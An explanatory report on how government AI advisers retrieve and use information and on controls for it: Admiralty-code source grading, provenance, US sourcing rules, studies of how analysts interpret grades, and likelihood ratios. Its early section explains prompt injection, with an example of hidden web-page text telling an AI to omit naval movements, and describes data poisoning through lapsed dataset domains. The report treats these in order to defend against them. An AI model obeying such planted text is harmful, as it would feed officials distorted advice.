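# Controlling what government AI advisers read: source grading, provenance and data hygiene

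## What a government AI adviser reads and how false information reaches it

A government AI adviser is a computer system that officials consult for summaries, answers and recommendations. It writes them with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and at least one national cabinet now run such systems. The model works only from material that people have supplied, either during its training or when an official asks a question. So people who can alter that material can alter the advice, often without breaking into any computer system.

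The defences against false information come mostly from older trades. Intelligence services have long graded their sources. Archivists keep an item's provenance, the record of where it came from and what people did to it. Database managers remove duplicates, errors and out-of-date entries, which is called data hygiene. Policymakers' dependence on others for information is also old. Martin, who writes under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence in *AI and expertise* as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service, because a policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations. An AI adviser adds another step, in which software selects the reports that bear on a question and condenses them.

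### One question, from prompt to answer

Suppose an analyst types "Is country X preparing to close the strait?" Products differ, but most then go through roughly the same steps.

The analyst's question becomes part of the prompt, the text the model receives. The agency's engineers have usually written another part in advance, with standing instructions on tone, citation and what to refuse. The analyst may also attach files, such as three diplomatic cables and a spreadsheet of tanker movements.

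The software then searches the agency's own corpus, its collection of documents. Engineers have already cut each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and run every passage through a second, smaller model. That model turns a passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers representing its meaning. The software makes an embedding of the question too, and looks for passages whose numbers point in nearly the same direction. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, it multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products and divides by the magnitudes of the two lists:

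cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The sum is easy to do by hand if each list has only two numbers. A question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage about minelayers at (0.6, 0.8) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Both lists have magnitude 1, so the sum needs no scaling. A passage about canteen contracts at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The software passes the few highest-scoring passages to the model.

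This calculation does not measure whether a report is true. A forged report about minelayers can score as high as a genuine one, and may score higher if the forger guessed the analyst's wording more closely than the honest reporter did.

Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, because the system retrieves documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes a very similar case, in which an Iraq analyst wants the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a private library of classified reports, then passes what it finds to a commercial model running on secure servers. Operators often set such systems to delete the questions and answers when the session ends. According to German, the design is meant to separate what the model learned in training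 from what it looks up.

Some advisers also run a live web search. For a question about the strait, that might return a news agency's story from the same morning, a ship-tracking site and several blogs. The blogs may all rest on one anonymous post. Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when several outlets repeat a single claim and readers mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

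Finally, the model draws on what it learned in training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the supplier has the model predict each next fragment of a vast body of text, mostly from the web. Computers adjust the model's weights after its errors. The weights are the numbers inside the model that store what it learned. They allow the model to write about the width of the strait, or about threats that X made years ago, without being given a document. Such sentences come with no record of their origin, and the knowledge behind them ends at the date when the supplier stopped collecting text.

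The analyst gets back a few paragraphs that mix all of these, with citations. The citations help because the analyst can open the passage and check, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A model can attach a citation to a sentence that the passage does not support, or to one that came from the model's weights. Even when the passage does support the sentence, the cited report may be false.

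### Who can write to the weights, the documents and the prompt

Information therefore enters by three routes: the weights, the retrieved documents, and the prompts and tool results. A tool is any outside function the software calls for the model, such as web search.

The main official reference on protecting this material is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers the data that organisations use to train and operate AI systems, and treats three risks in detail: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which live data gradually diverges from the model's training data.

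The supplier chooses the text used to train a model's **weights**, but that text may come from anyone who published on the web before the supplier collected it. NSA and its partners point out that some large datasets link to websites whose addresses have lapsed, so a stranger who buys an address controls what later users of the dataset download from it. This is one way to carry out data poisoning, which means planting false or harmful material in data that a model is trained on or searches. An agency also supplies training text if it trains a model further on its own files, which the Pentagon has reportedly discussed doing with secret data. Of the three routes, this is the slowest way for false information to get in. It is also the hardest to clean, because nobody can look up one false claim in the weights and delete it like a database entry.

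**Retrieved documents.** False information can enter an index even when the agency owns it, because the officers who file reports, the sources they quote, allied services, and the contractors who prepare the files all affect what it contains. German describes one such contractor, Unstructured, which converts messy internal files, including unusual classified formats, into searchable text. A conversion error as small as dropping the word "not" can change what a report says.

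Officials can also fill the index with a model's own output. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) cites a US official who said their team had been ordered not to bring in any product without running it through AI at least once. If staff then file those products where the adviser searches, the adviser can retrieve a model's earlier errors in office documents that carry a colleague's name.

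**Prompts and tool results.** This text comes from the user, the engineers who write the standing instructions, and whoever wrote the files the user uploads and the web pages a search returns. A stranger can therefore add text through this route within minutes of the user's question.

Text written by strangers can contain prompt injections as well as falsehoods. A prompt injection is text in a document that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the agency's instructions, the analyst's question and the documents as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between what it should act on and what it should only read. For example, a web page about shipping in the strait could contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling any AI system to leave naval movements out of its summary. A model that obeyed would omit true information found in other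 documents, even if every fact on the page itself was correct. A passage in the agency's own index can have the same effect if the injected text has already been added there.

### Authenticity, reliability and truth

People who say they have "verified" an item may have checked any of three things: whether it is authentic, meaning it came unaltered from the person or body named on it; whether that source is reliable, judging by its past record; or whether the content is true.

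Suppose the navy of X publishes a digitally signed notice of a minelaying exercise in the strait next Tuesday. The signature is valid, so the notice is authentic. But the navy is an unreliable source, because over the past five years it has called off or invented about half of the exercises it announced. On Tuesday, satellite images show the minelayers at work, so this notice was true. Conversely, a trusted agent with a ten-year record can pass on a false rumour in good faith.

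A check that answers one of these questions doesn't answer the others. NSA and its partners say this about Content Credentials, signed provenance records that travel with a photograph or video. The records help a reader judge where an item came from and how it was edited, but they cannot on their own establish that the content is true. Intelligence officers have long graded source and content separately, and the Admiralty code gives one mark to the source and another to the report. An AI adviser tends to lose this distinction. Unless engineers pass the marks along with the text, the model receives the signed notice, the agent's rumour and the anonymous blog as similar-looking prose.

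The remedy for false content depends on its cause. Some of it is honest error. The agencies mention a data feed whose units change from miles to kilometres without the model's training data reflecting the change. In a feed of ship positions, that would show a patrol boat far from its true position. The fix is to find the fault and reissue the data. Some false content is out of date. A report that X's minelayers are in dry dock may have been right in March but dangerously wrong by June. Such a document needs a date, and the index needs a rule for retiring it. Other false content is planted deliberately by an opponent who will try again, so whoever finds one planted item has to correct it and look for others from the same source.

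These are hard to tell apart from the outside. As a rule of thumb for systems in operation, NSA and its partners say that gradual changes in performance suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest that someone is trying to compromise the model. That seems reasonable when engineers can measure a system's accuracy every day, but it gives little protection in the strait case, where one planted report may change one important answer without changing the average score. A patient opponent can also make changes gradually so that they look like drift.

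### Systems in use in late 2026

Government use of these models on secret material goes back to at least May 2024, when Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped US government network, one with no connection to the internet. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that about 10,000 people could in theory use it. The model was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. William Chappell of Microsoft said that this would keep the model "clean" and stop it from absorbing secrets. This design kept secrets out of the weights, but it didn't affect what the weights already held from pretraining or correct errors in the files that analysts gave the model.

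Today's deployments are far larger. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI portal, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and announced versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The department has cleared all three for sensitive but unclassified data. About 3 million military and civilian workers have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, 2026). The ChatGPT version centres on chat, uploaded files, projects and custom assistants, so much of what it reads enters through the prompt, in documents that staff choose to upload.

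Senior officials have given conflicting figures for how many people use the GenAI.mil portal. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used it, about half a million of them almost every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to another senior official. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the portal, so the officials were presumably counting differently or one figure was out of date. Both statements are authentic, and both officials were in a position to know. An AI adviser that retrieved only one of the articles would cite it correctly without indicating that the figures conflict.

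Mazol also said that the department would put frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, on its secret and top-secret networks. Some were already there. Palantir's Maven Smart System, built for command and control and for combining intelligence from many sources, runs commercial models on classified systems and has more than 100,000 users. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's, but had moved about 90% of its classified work, including all of Maven's, to other suppliers after a contract dispute with the company. Having several suppliers lets an analyst compare the answers that different models give from their training data. This is a weaker check than it seems, because the suppliers draw on much of the same web.

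It is less clear who is responsible for what Maven reads. The Pentagon office in charge of Maven, recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, has removed most of its leaders from its website. In November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

In April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and check drafts against the agency's standards. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and reports that no human was involved in writing the first report. This difference matters because an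 analyst who drafts alongside a model has at least a chance of noticing a bad source.

The United Arab Emirates has brought AI advice closest to the top of government. In September 2026 its Cabinet launched an adviser made up of 32 specialised AI advisers, which assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each proposal put to ministers. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, their recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". In that announcement, the Cabinet did not name the sources or the people who approve them. An approved list can narrow what the advisers retrieve, but it does not control the text a supplier used to train the underlying model.

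| Route | Who can write to it | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier; anyone who published on the web before the supplier collected its text | Require the supplier to disclose its training data; test the model for false claims with retrieval switched off |
| Retrieved documents | Reporting officers and their sources, allied services, contractors, staff who file AI drafts | Grade sources; check provenance; screen documents before they enter the index; separate classified material |
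| Prompts and tool results | Users, the agency's engineers, authors of uploaded files and web pages | Limit web search to an allowlist (a list of approved sources); screen incoming text for prompt injection; restrict what the model can do after reading it |

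## Grading a source and a report with the Admiralty code

Grading is the oldest of the controls on retrieved documents. The Admiralty code grades the source with a letter and the report with a number, so B2 means a probably true report from a usually reliable source. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* traces the practice to 1939, when Britain's Director of Naval Intelligence needed a quick way to grade the many reports from ships, agents and allied services. NATO later adopted the code, which is named after the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy.

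### The twelve grades

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (AJP-2.1) gives each grade a label of only a few words. Graders have to look up the definitions in an older NATO agreement, STANAG 2511 of January 2003. Dragos's paper *STANAG 2511* reproduces the agreement's wording.

| Grade | Label in AJP-2.1 | Definition of 2003, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source that officers can depend on with confidence |
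| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, though some doubt remains in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally in the past; deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Past use has shown it to be unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Not used before |
| 1 | Completely credible | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject |
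| 2 | Probably true | The source may not be independent, but earlier reports make the item likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a higher grade, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Flatly contradicts earlier information, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
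| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing is known that would allow a comparison |

E and 5 are the worst grades, although F and 6 come last in the table. Officers grade a source E when they have used it and found it worthless, and F when they have no record to judge it by. The US Army's version of the scale, which Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, adds that an F source "may or may not be reliable". Similarly, officers grade a report 5 when they have evidence against it, and 6 when they lack evidence either way.

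If an engineer converts grades A to F into scores from 5 down to 0, a new defector whose reliability is unknown (F) ranks below a proven fabricator (E). A filter that admits only sources graded C or better also excludes the defector, and the analyst may never find out, because an answer rarely shows which sources were excluded. It is safer to store F and 6 as "unknown" and decide separately what the adviser may do with unknown items.

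The definitions also vary between versions. In 2003 the label for 1 was "Confirmed by other sources", which describes a test that a second person can repeat. Another version's label, "Completely credible", sounds more like an impression. The meaning of 4 differs too. Pangea Research's example of a 4 is a tip about crime in a sector where the police have no other coverage. Under the 2003 wording, the same tip is a 6. Two allied services can therefore send an adviser identical reports with different numbers, so the database should record which definitions the grader used. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, now lists the June 2016 edition of AJP-2.1 as inactive, so a builder should ask NATO for the current text before choosing a set of definitions.

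### From the original source to the grade

The grader starts by finding out who first made the claim. If a newspaper quotes a ministry, the ministry is the source of the claim, and the newspaper is the source only for the fact that the ministry said it. If an attaché with a perfect record passes on a stranger's remark, the attaché gets an A for relaying it accurately, but the stranger still gets an F as the source of the claim.

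The grader then chooses the letter by asking whether the source could have seen or heard what it reported, how its earlier reports turned out, and what it stands to gain. Only reports that somebody later checked should count towards the record, because unchecked reports show only that a source is productive. For a sensor, such as a radar or a camera, NATO tells evaluators to rely on what they know of its accuracy. Motive is harder to express as a letter. An exile who wants a war may have a good record and still slant a crucial report, so the grader should also describe the motive in words.

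The report then gets its number, preferably from a second grader who cannot see the letter. NATO asks evaluators to consider the two separately so that neither influences the other, but people in experiments have found this hard to do. Hiding the letter on the screen is simple. The second grader still needs to trace where reports came from to judge whether they are independent. A code number for each origin makes this possible without revealing the source's reputation.

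Once the origins are known, the grader collects other reports of the same claim and discards any that trace back to the same origin. If the grader skips this step, circular reporting can lead to a grade of 1 that isn't justified. Circular reporting happens inside armed forces as well as on the web. NATO warns that intermediate units may retransmit a single-source report until it seems to come from everywhere. The 2003 definitions guard against this by reserving 1 for items that certainly have a different origin from the other reports. If the grader only suspects that they are independent, the highest grade available is 2. This safeguard matters more with an AI adviser, because five copies of a report have nearly identical embeddings and can fill the top five places in a search.

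Finally, the grader compares the report with what the target usually does. This is a weakness of the scale, because a true and early warning may well earn a 4 or 5 when a country is about to break its own pattern, for example by closing a strait for the first time. NATO acknowledges a natural inclination to exclude the unexpected. A 5 should therefore prompt an analyst to look for more evidence, and software should not delete or hide the report.

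### Who grades, and for how long

Under NATO's procedure, intelligence staff grade an item after receiving and filing it but before analysing it. According to the doctrine, the grade depends partly on the evaluator's subjective judgment. Staff may skip the formal grade if analysts go through the same reasoning in their heads. This exemption doesn't work for an AI adviser, because it can't use a grade that nobody wrote down.

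The officer who handles a source can propose the letter, and an analyst who covers the subject can assign the number. The handler knows the source's record best but also has a career interest in the source, so a third person should approve the letter. Having three people review each item is too slow for an agency that takes in thousands of web pages a day. It can instead grade the publisher's record by hand, leave the number at "not yet graded", and save the full procedure for reports that bear on an important answer. "Not yet graded" needs its own code, because a 6 means that somebody tried to judge the report and could not.

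NATO's paragraphs on evaluation set no expiry date for grades, so each agency has to choose its own. A yearly review of source letters seems a reasonable minimum, with an immediate review if a source loses access, a website changes owner, or an important report proves false. Report numbers can change much faster. A 6 may become a 1 on the day a second, independent report arrives, and agencies should review a forecast's number once the predicted date has passed. They should keep the old grade on file with the new one, because without it nobody can reconstruct why the adviser gave an earlier answer.

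The record for each item needs the exact claim, its original source and any intermediaries, both grades, the graders' names, and a sentence of reasoning. It should list the reports the grader counted as corroboration. It also needs separate dates for the event, the report and the grading, since a report graded today may describe a port as it was last month.

### Five items about the strait

Suppose the analyst who asked about country X and the strait now has five items, all from the same week.

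| Item | Claim | Letter | Number | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour clerk, an agent for 11 years | Crews loaded mines onto two minelayers at pier 4 on Tuesday night | B: officers checked 30 of his reports and 27 were right | 2: an allied service reports the same, but will not name its source | B2 |
| Press release from X's defence ministry | Both ships have been in dry dock for a month | D: 8 of its last 12 checkable statements on ship movements were false | 5: a satellite image contradicts it | D5 |
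| Social-media account opened on Monday | The ships will sail on Friday | F: no record | 6: nothing to compare it with | F6 |
| Commercial satellite company | Both ships were at pier 4 on Wednesday morning | A: six years of accurate positions and times | 1: the clerk places them there independently | A1 |
| AI-written summary of the other four | All of the above | None | None | Those of its inputs |

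The clerk's report doesn't get a 1 because the allied service hasn't said who its source is. It may have its own man on the pier, or it may be paying the same clerk. Until someone finds out, the grader can't be certain that the two reports have separate origins. The satellite image shows the ships but not what is in their holds, so it can't confirm that mines are aboard. A grader who treated "ships at pier 4" and "mines aboard" as one claim would have given both a 1.

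The ministry's claim about the dry dock gets a 5 because the image contradicts it, regardless of the ministry's poor record. If the press release had placed the ships at pier 4, its grade would have been D1. The 5 also applies only to the claim about the dry dock. The ministry certainly issued a denial, and an analyst may learn from it what X wants others to believe.

The new account's grade, F6, is the most common pair in open-source work, according to Pangea Research. It should not count for or against the post. If the ships do sail on Friday, the account will have one correct report on its record.

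A summary that combines several inputs needs more than one grade. Suppose the adviser writes that crews have loaded mines onto two ships at pier 4, and that the ships will sail on Friday despite the ministry's denial. "Friday" rests entirely on an account that is a few days old, and a single grade for the summary would hide this. An average of B2, D5, F6 and A1 has no meaning, and using the best of the four would give the sailing date the same grade as a satellite image. The software should therefore attach each input's grade to the words that depend on it: B2 to the loading, A1 to the ships' position, F6 to the date, and D5 to the content of the denial.

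The model should not earn a letter for summarising well, either. It had no access to the harbour, and a good record of condensing documents is not evidence about mines. A letter would also cause errors later. Suppose an officer grades the summary B and files it where the adviser searches. The following week, another analyst's search returns both the summary and the clerk's report. The analyst takes them for two sources and raises the clerk's 2 to a 1, even though the summary's claim came from the clerk.

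A summary may also contain a sentence that matches nothing in the inputs, because the model generated it from its weights. Such a sentence has no grade to carry over, and even F6 would be wrong because it implies that a source exists. The analyst should find a document that supports the sentence or cut it. If the model adds a conclusion, such as that X is preparing to close the strait, a named analyst must adopt or reject that judgment.

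Some AI output deserves its own grade. A program that identifies ships in images produces a new observation. Engineers can measure its error rate on images whose contents they already know, so officers can grade the program as they would a sensor.

### One website, several letters

A single letter is enough for the clerk because he reports on one harbour, but a website may cover topics from decrees to battle casualties. X's state news agency might reproduce new laws perfectly, name new admirals correctly, and lie about every ship sunk. An overall C would understate its value on laws and overstate it on losses. The register should therefore hold a letter for each pairing of source and topic, such as "state news agency, legislation: A" and "state news agency, naval losses: E". Likewise, the satellite company's A applies to positions and times, while its staff's commentary on X's intentions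 starts at F.

Grading a source on more topics leaves fewer checked reports to support each letter. If officers have checked 40 of a site's reports, eight topics leave an average of five reports for each letter, and some topics will have none. Three or four broad topics are probably as many as most sources can support. A social-media platform shouldn't have a letter, because the accounts on it are the sources.

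### What US sourcing rules add

Pangea Research notes that the two-character code has no field for motive or for the age of the information. The code also gives an F both to an anonymous account created this morning and to a long-established one with a verified owner, if neither has a reporting record. Under their rules, US intelligence agencies supply much of this missing information in prose.

The main US sourcing rules are in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive to cover finished analysis that an agency sends to outside readers. Writers must add a numbered endnote each time they cite a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The endnote names the originator, states the date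 and classification, and gives an identifier precise enough for a reader to find the document. It should point to the "most original source" that an analyst can properly use, which helps prevent circular reporting.

The endnote or the main text must also contain a **source descriptor**, a short account of whatever affects the source's quality or credibility. ODNI's factors include access, motivation, possible bias, expertise, possible deception, and whether the information is still current. The clerk's descriptor might read: "Harbour employee with direct access to berthing schedules; mostly accurate since 2015; paid for each report; watched the loading at night from about 200 metres." A reader can then see why the clerk is graded B, that he has a financial reason to keep reporting, and that he may have misjudged what he saw in the dark.

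Analysts must take the descriptor for an intelligence or diplomatic report from the report itself, and must flag and explain any substantial change. They may write their own descriptors for most public material. An AI adviser should follow the same rule and copy descriptors word for word, since shortening "mostly accurate; paid for each report" to "mostly accurate" removes the warning about payment. ODNI also strongly encourages analysts to include a source summary statement, in which they assess the evidence as a whole. In the strait case, they would use it to warn readers that the claim about mines may rest on one man.

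Three of the directive's housekeeping rules affect what belongs in an index:

- Agencies must keep a copy of any changeable source, such as a web page, for at least a year. An adviser that searches the web should save each page as it stood when the model read it.
- In a crisis an agency may send out analysis without full sourcing, but must reissue it within 30 days. The index should replace the first version when the second arrives.
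- Agencies strip the sourcing from versions meant for the public. An adviser that indexes the public version of an assessment loses every descriptor in it.

In December 2024 ODNI added a standard for open sources, ICS 206-01. Federal News Network reported that the new standard replaced one from 2017 that was not public. It covers publicly available information, commercially available information, and the open-source intelligence that analysts produce from the two. Pangea Research explains in a guide to the standard that the first two need different treatment because a reader can look up a court filing but may have to buy a subscription to check a commercial database. If a company sells data that it did not create, the citation should identify who created the data, where it is held and what anyone has changed. This rule would cover a satellite company that resells another firm's images after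 using its own software to add ship names.

The standard also requires analysts to cite their use of AI, which the 2017 version did not mention. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists what to record: the tool's name, the model version and settings, measures of its performance, and the origin of its training data. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces ODNI's sample descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor names an invented platform and quotes the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. This shows a reader how the text was produced, but not whether the cited articles exist or support it. The sources used for an AI-written text still need their own citations and grades.

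Pangea Research reads the standard as treating AI tools as sources, with a tool's training data as its "access" and its accuracy rate as its reliability. The analogy suits a program that identifies ships but not a model that writes summaries, because the model's training data contained no view of pier 4 on Tuesday night. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Chris Rasmussen, ODNI's senior adviser on open-source intelligence, described a more modest aim, which is that analysts who use a machine's judgments or scores should be able to cite them and how the machine arrived at them.

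Both documents remain on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page, with a notice that the office is reviewing its policies for compliance with executive direction. Even if the review leaves them unchanged, they have a gap where AI advisers are concerned. As Pangea Research describes the standard, finished assessments need full citations and descriptors, routine media summaries need only identify their sources, and internal research databases need good metadata but no formal citations. An adviser's index is an internal research database. ODNI tells agencies to minimise sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, as MeriTalk reported, but an agency could comply with all of this and still give its model thousands of documents without a single descriptor. Each document needs its grade and descriptor when it enters the index, because the model will already have used it by the time an analyst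 writes the endnotes.

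## How consistently analysts use the grades, and how to turn them into probabilities

The grade an AI adviser receives with each document reflects the habits of the person who assigned it. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested how people use these grades, mostly with American, Canadian and British officers and analysts. They have found that graders seldom assign the two marks independently, and that readers attach very different probabilities to the same mark.

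### How officers assign the grades

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports that US Army intelligence staff had filed during field exercises. Fewer than half of the reports carried both marks. Of 695 pairs of marks, 608 (87%) matched (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), according to Icard's *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024). About three-quarters of the pairs were B2, and more than half of the 36 possible pairs never appeared. Nobody used D1, or D5, which was the grade for the defence ministry's claim about the dry dock.

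A matching pair of grades isn't always a mistake, because reliable sources tend to send true reports. But B2 is so common that it looks like a default. Irwin and Mandel, quoted in the philosophical essay *From Unreliable Sources*, suggest that graders choose it to present a report as valuable without sounding overconfident.

In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with their school's answers. The officers' letter grades differed from the school's about 15% of the time, and their number grades about 49% of the time. A flow chart that led them through simple questions didn't improve their grading, so an agency shouldn't assume that a better form will fix its own.

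### How officers read the grades

The most detailed test of how readers interpret the grades is Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975). Samet had 37 US Army captains, all close to finishing a course for intelligence officers, complete the same exercises twice, two weeks apart. Another 12 officers attended both sessions, but Samet excluded them because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results probably make the scale look better than it is.

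In one exercise the captains saw a report with only a letter or only a number, and estimated the probability that it was true.

| Letter alone | Mean probability | Number alone | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 1 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.73 | 2 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.57 | 3 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.36 | 4 | 0.38 |
| E | 0.18 | 5 | 0.21 |

These averages fall in sensible steps, but the captains disagreed widely. Answers for C ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and answers for D from 0.15 to 0.70. One captain therefore trusted a "not usually reliable" source more than another trusted a "fairly reliable" one.

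When a report carried both marks, the number affected the captains' estimates more than the letter did. Making the number one step worse lowered the estimates by about 0.15 on average, while making the letter one step worse lowered them by about 0.07. Only 10 of the 37 captains treated the two marks as independent, as doctrine requires. The other 27 expected an A to come with a 1, a B with a 2, and so on, which is the pattern Baker and colleagues had found in the field.

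The captains' choices also contradicted their own probability estimates. In another exercise, they were given two reports, each naming a different camp as the target of an attack, and had to choose the likelier one from the grades alone, such as A3 against C1. A captain who chose the A3 report should also have given A3 the higher probability when asked for a figure. In about a third of cases, the two probabilities were equal or the rejected report's was higher, according to *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025).

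### Whether conflicting marks make judgments less stable

Mandel and colleagues (2023) asked small groups of analysts to judge the same grades twice. Their two judgments differed more when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, than when they agreed, as in A1 or E5. This finding did not hold up when Kelly and colleagues, who include Mandel, repeated the test with more people.

The participants were 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades with no report attached. For each grade, they moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurate and informative a report with that grade would be, and how likely they were to use it. They answered each question twice in the same session.

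The analysts were most consistent on partly conflicting grades, such as A3 and C1. They were less consistent on fully conflicting grades (d = 0.28) and least consistent on fully matching ones (d = 0.65). The statistic d measures the size of a difference in standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The non-experts were also more consistent on partly than on fully conflicting grades (d = 0.24), but their other differences were not statistically significant.

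The earlier result seems to have come largely from the scoring rule. Under the 2023 rule, the expected error shrinks as judgments approach 0 or 100, and analysts tend to make such judgments when the grades match, as in A1 or E5. Kelly and colleagues instead used a rule that mildly penalises extreme judgments. When they applied it to the 2023 data, the mean error was 0.20 for partly conflicting grades, 0.23 for fully conflicting ones and 0.30 for matching ones.

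Neither rule is neutral, so the fairest comparison is between grades that analysts judge to be similarly middling. In the 2023 data, C3 had a lower error (0.16) than A5 (0.21) or E1 (0.24), but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. Conflict between a grade's letter and number may have some effect, but the evidence is too weak to assume that analysts read every A5 or E1 erratically.

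The wording of the question also affected the answers. The analysts rated E1 as more likely than A5 to be accurate (d = 0.27), but rated A5 as more trustworthy. Asking users "Do you trust this?" on a screen may therefore lead them to give the letter more weight. On most other measures the letter and number had about equal influence, unlike in Samet's study, so no single weighting of the two fits both results. Samet's captains were judging an imminent attack, whereas these analysts saw only the grades.

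### What the adviser inherits, and why to keep the scale

If three-quarters of an archive is graded B2, a filter that admits B2 and better removes at most a quarter of it, and software that ranks documents by grade gives most of them the same rank. Engineers should count how often each grader used each letter-number pair before they build anything on the grades.

A matching pair may also record only one judgment. If an officer chose a 2 because the harbour clerk had a B, software that treats the letter and the number as separate evidence counts the clerk's track record twice. To find out how common this is, the agency could have other officers regrade a random sample of a few hundred reports without seeing the letters. If their numbers often differ from the archived ones, the archived numbers deserve little weight.

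Samet wanted to replace the pair with a single probability that the report is true, and to keep each source's record separately. Of the 37 captains, 21 also preferred a single scale. But the same experiment provides the strongest evidence for keeping the code, because officers largely agree that a C3 report ranks below a B2, even though they disagree about how likely it is to be true. When Samet ranked the 25 pairs by the probability that each captain gave them, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

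A single probability would also be hard to correct. If the clerk turns out to be a double agent, staff who have kept his letter grade separate can change it and review every report that depended on it. They couldn't do this if a grader had merged his record with everything else into "0.8". Samet also expected it to be very hard to get graders to produce accurate probabilities. It seems better to let people keep using the letters and numbers, and to measure what those grades have meant in the past.

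### From a grade to a probability

The measurement needed is a **likelihood ratio**, which shows how strongly a report favours one possibility over another:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the event happened) / P(report, if it did not)

A ratio of 1 means that the report is no evidence either way. To use the ratio, the analyst needs a prior, which is the probability of the event before the report arrived. The analyst converts the prior to odds by dividing it by the probability that the event did not happen, and then multiplies:

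new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose analysts put the chance that crews loaded mines on Tuesday night at 20%. A source then reports that the crews did load mines. This source reports such an event 85% of the time when it has happened and 15% of the time when it has not.

1. The likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.67.
2. The prior odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25.
3. The new odds are 0.25 × 5.67, or about 1.42.
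4. The new probability is 1.42 / (1 + 1.42), or about 59%.

Counting nights gives the same answer. Crews load mines on 40 of 200 nights. The source reports 34 of those loadings and sends 24 false reports on the other 160 nights. Of its 58 reports, 34 (59%) are true.

The result depends heavily on the prior. The same report raises a prior of 5% to 23% and a prior of 50% to 85%, so a grade of B can't stand for one fixed probability of truth.

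The 0.85 comes from a NATO research paper, as a value for "usually reliable". The calculation assumes it is a hit rate, the share of real events that the source reports. But "usually reliable" more naturally describes the share of a source's reports that turn out to be true, which is only 59% in the example. The figure itself is also open to doubt, because Samet's captains gave B a mean of 0.73.

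Officers found 27 of the clerk's 30 checked reports to be right, but those checks don't cover the loadings he missed or the nights when he correctly reported nothing. An agency can calculate his hit rate and false-alarm rate only if it has another way of knowing what happened on those nights.

The 15% false-alarm rate is a second assumption, since the two rates need not add up to 100%. The source's report raises the probability to 81% if his false-alarm rate is 5%, but only to 41% if it is 30%.

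Few human sources have a record long enough to measure both rates. The agency can pool the records of sources that have the same letter grade and report on the same topic, then run the calculation with a low and a high estimate. A range such as 40% to 80% represents what the agency knows more fairly than a single figure of 59%. Even a long record can mislead. *From Unreliable Sources* warns that an opponent can let a source send many true but trivial reports before using it for one important lie.

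### What a second report adds

If a second source with the same rates independently reports the loading, the analyst multiplies again, which raises the odds from 1.42 to about 8.03 and the probability to 89%.

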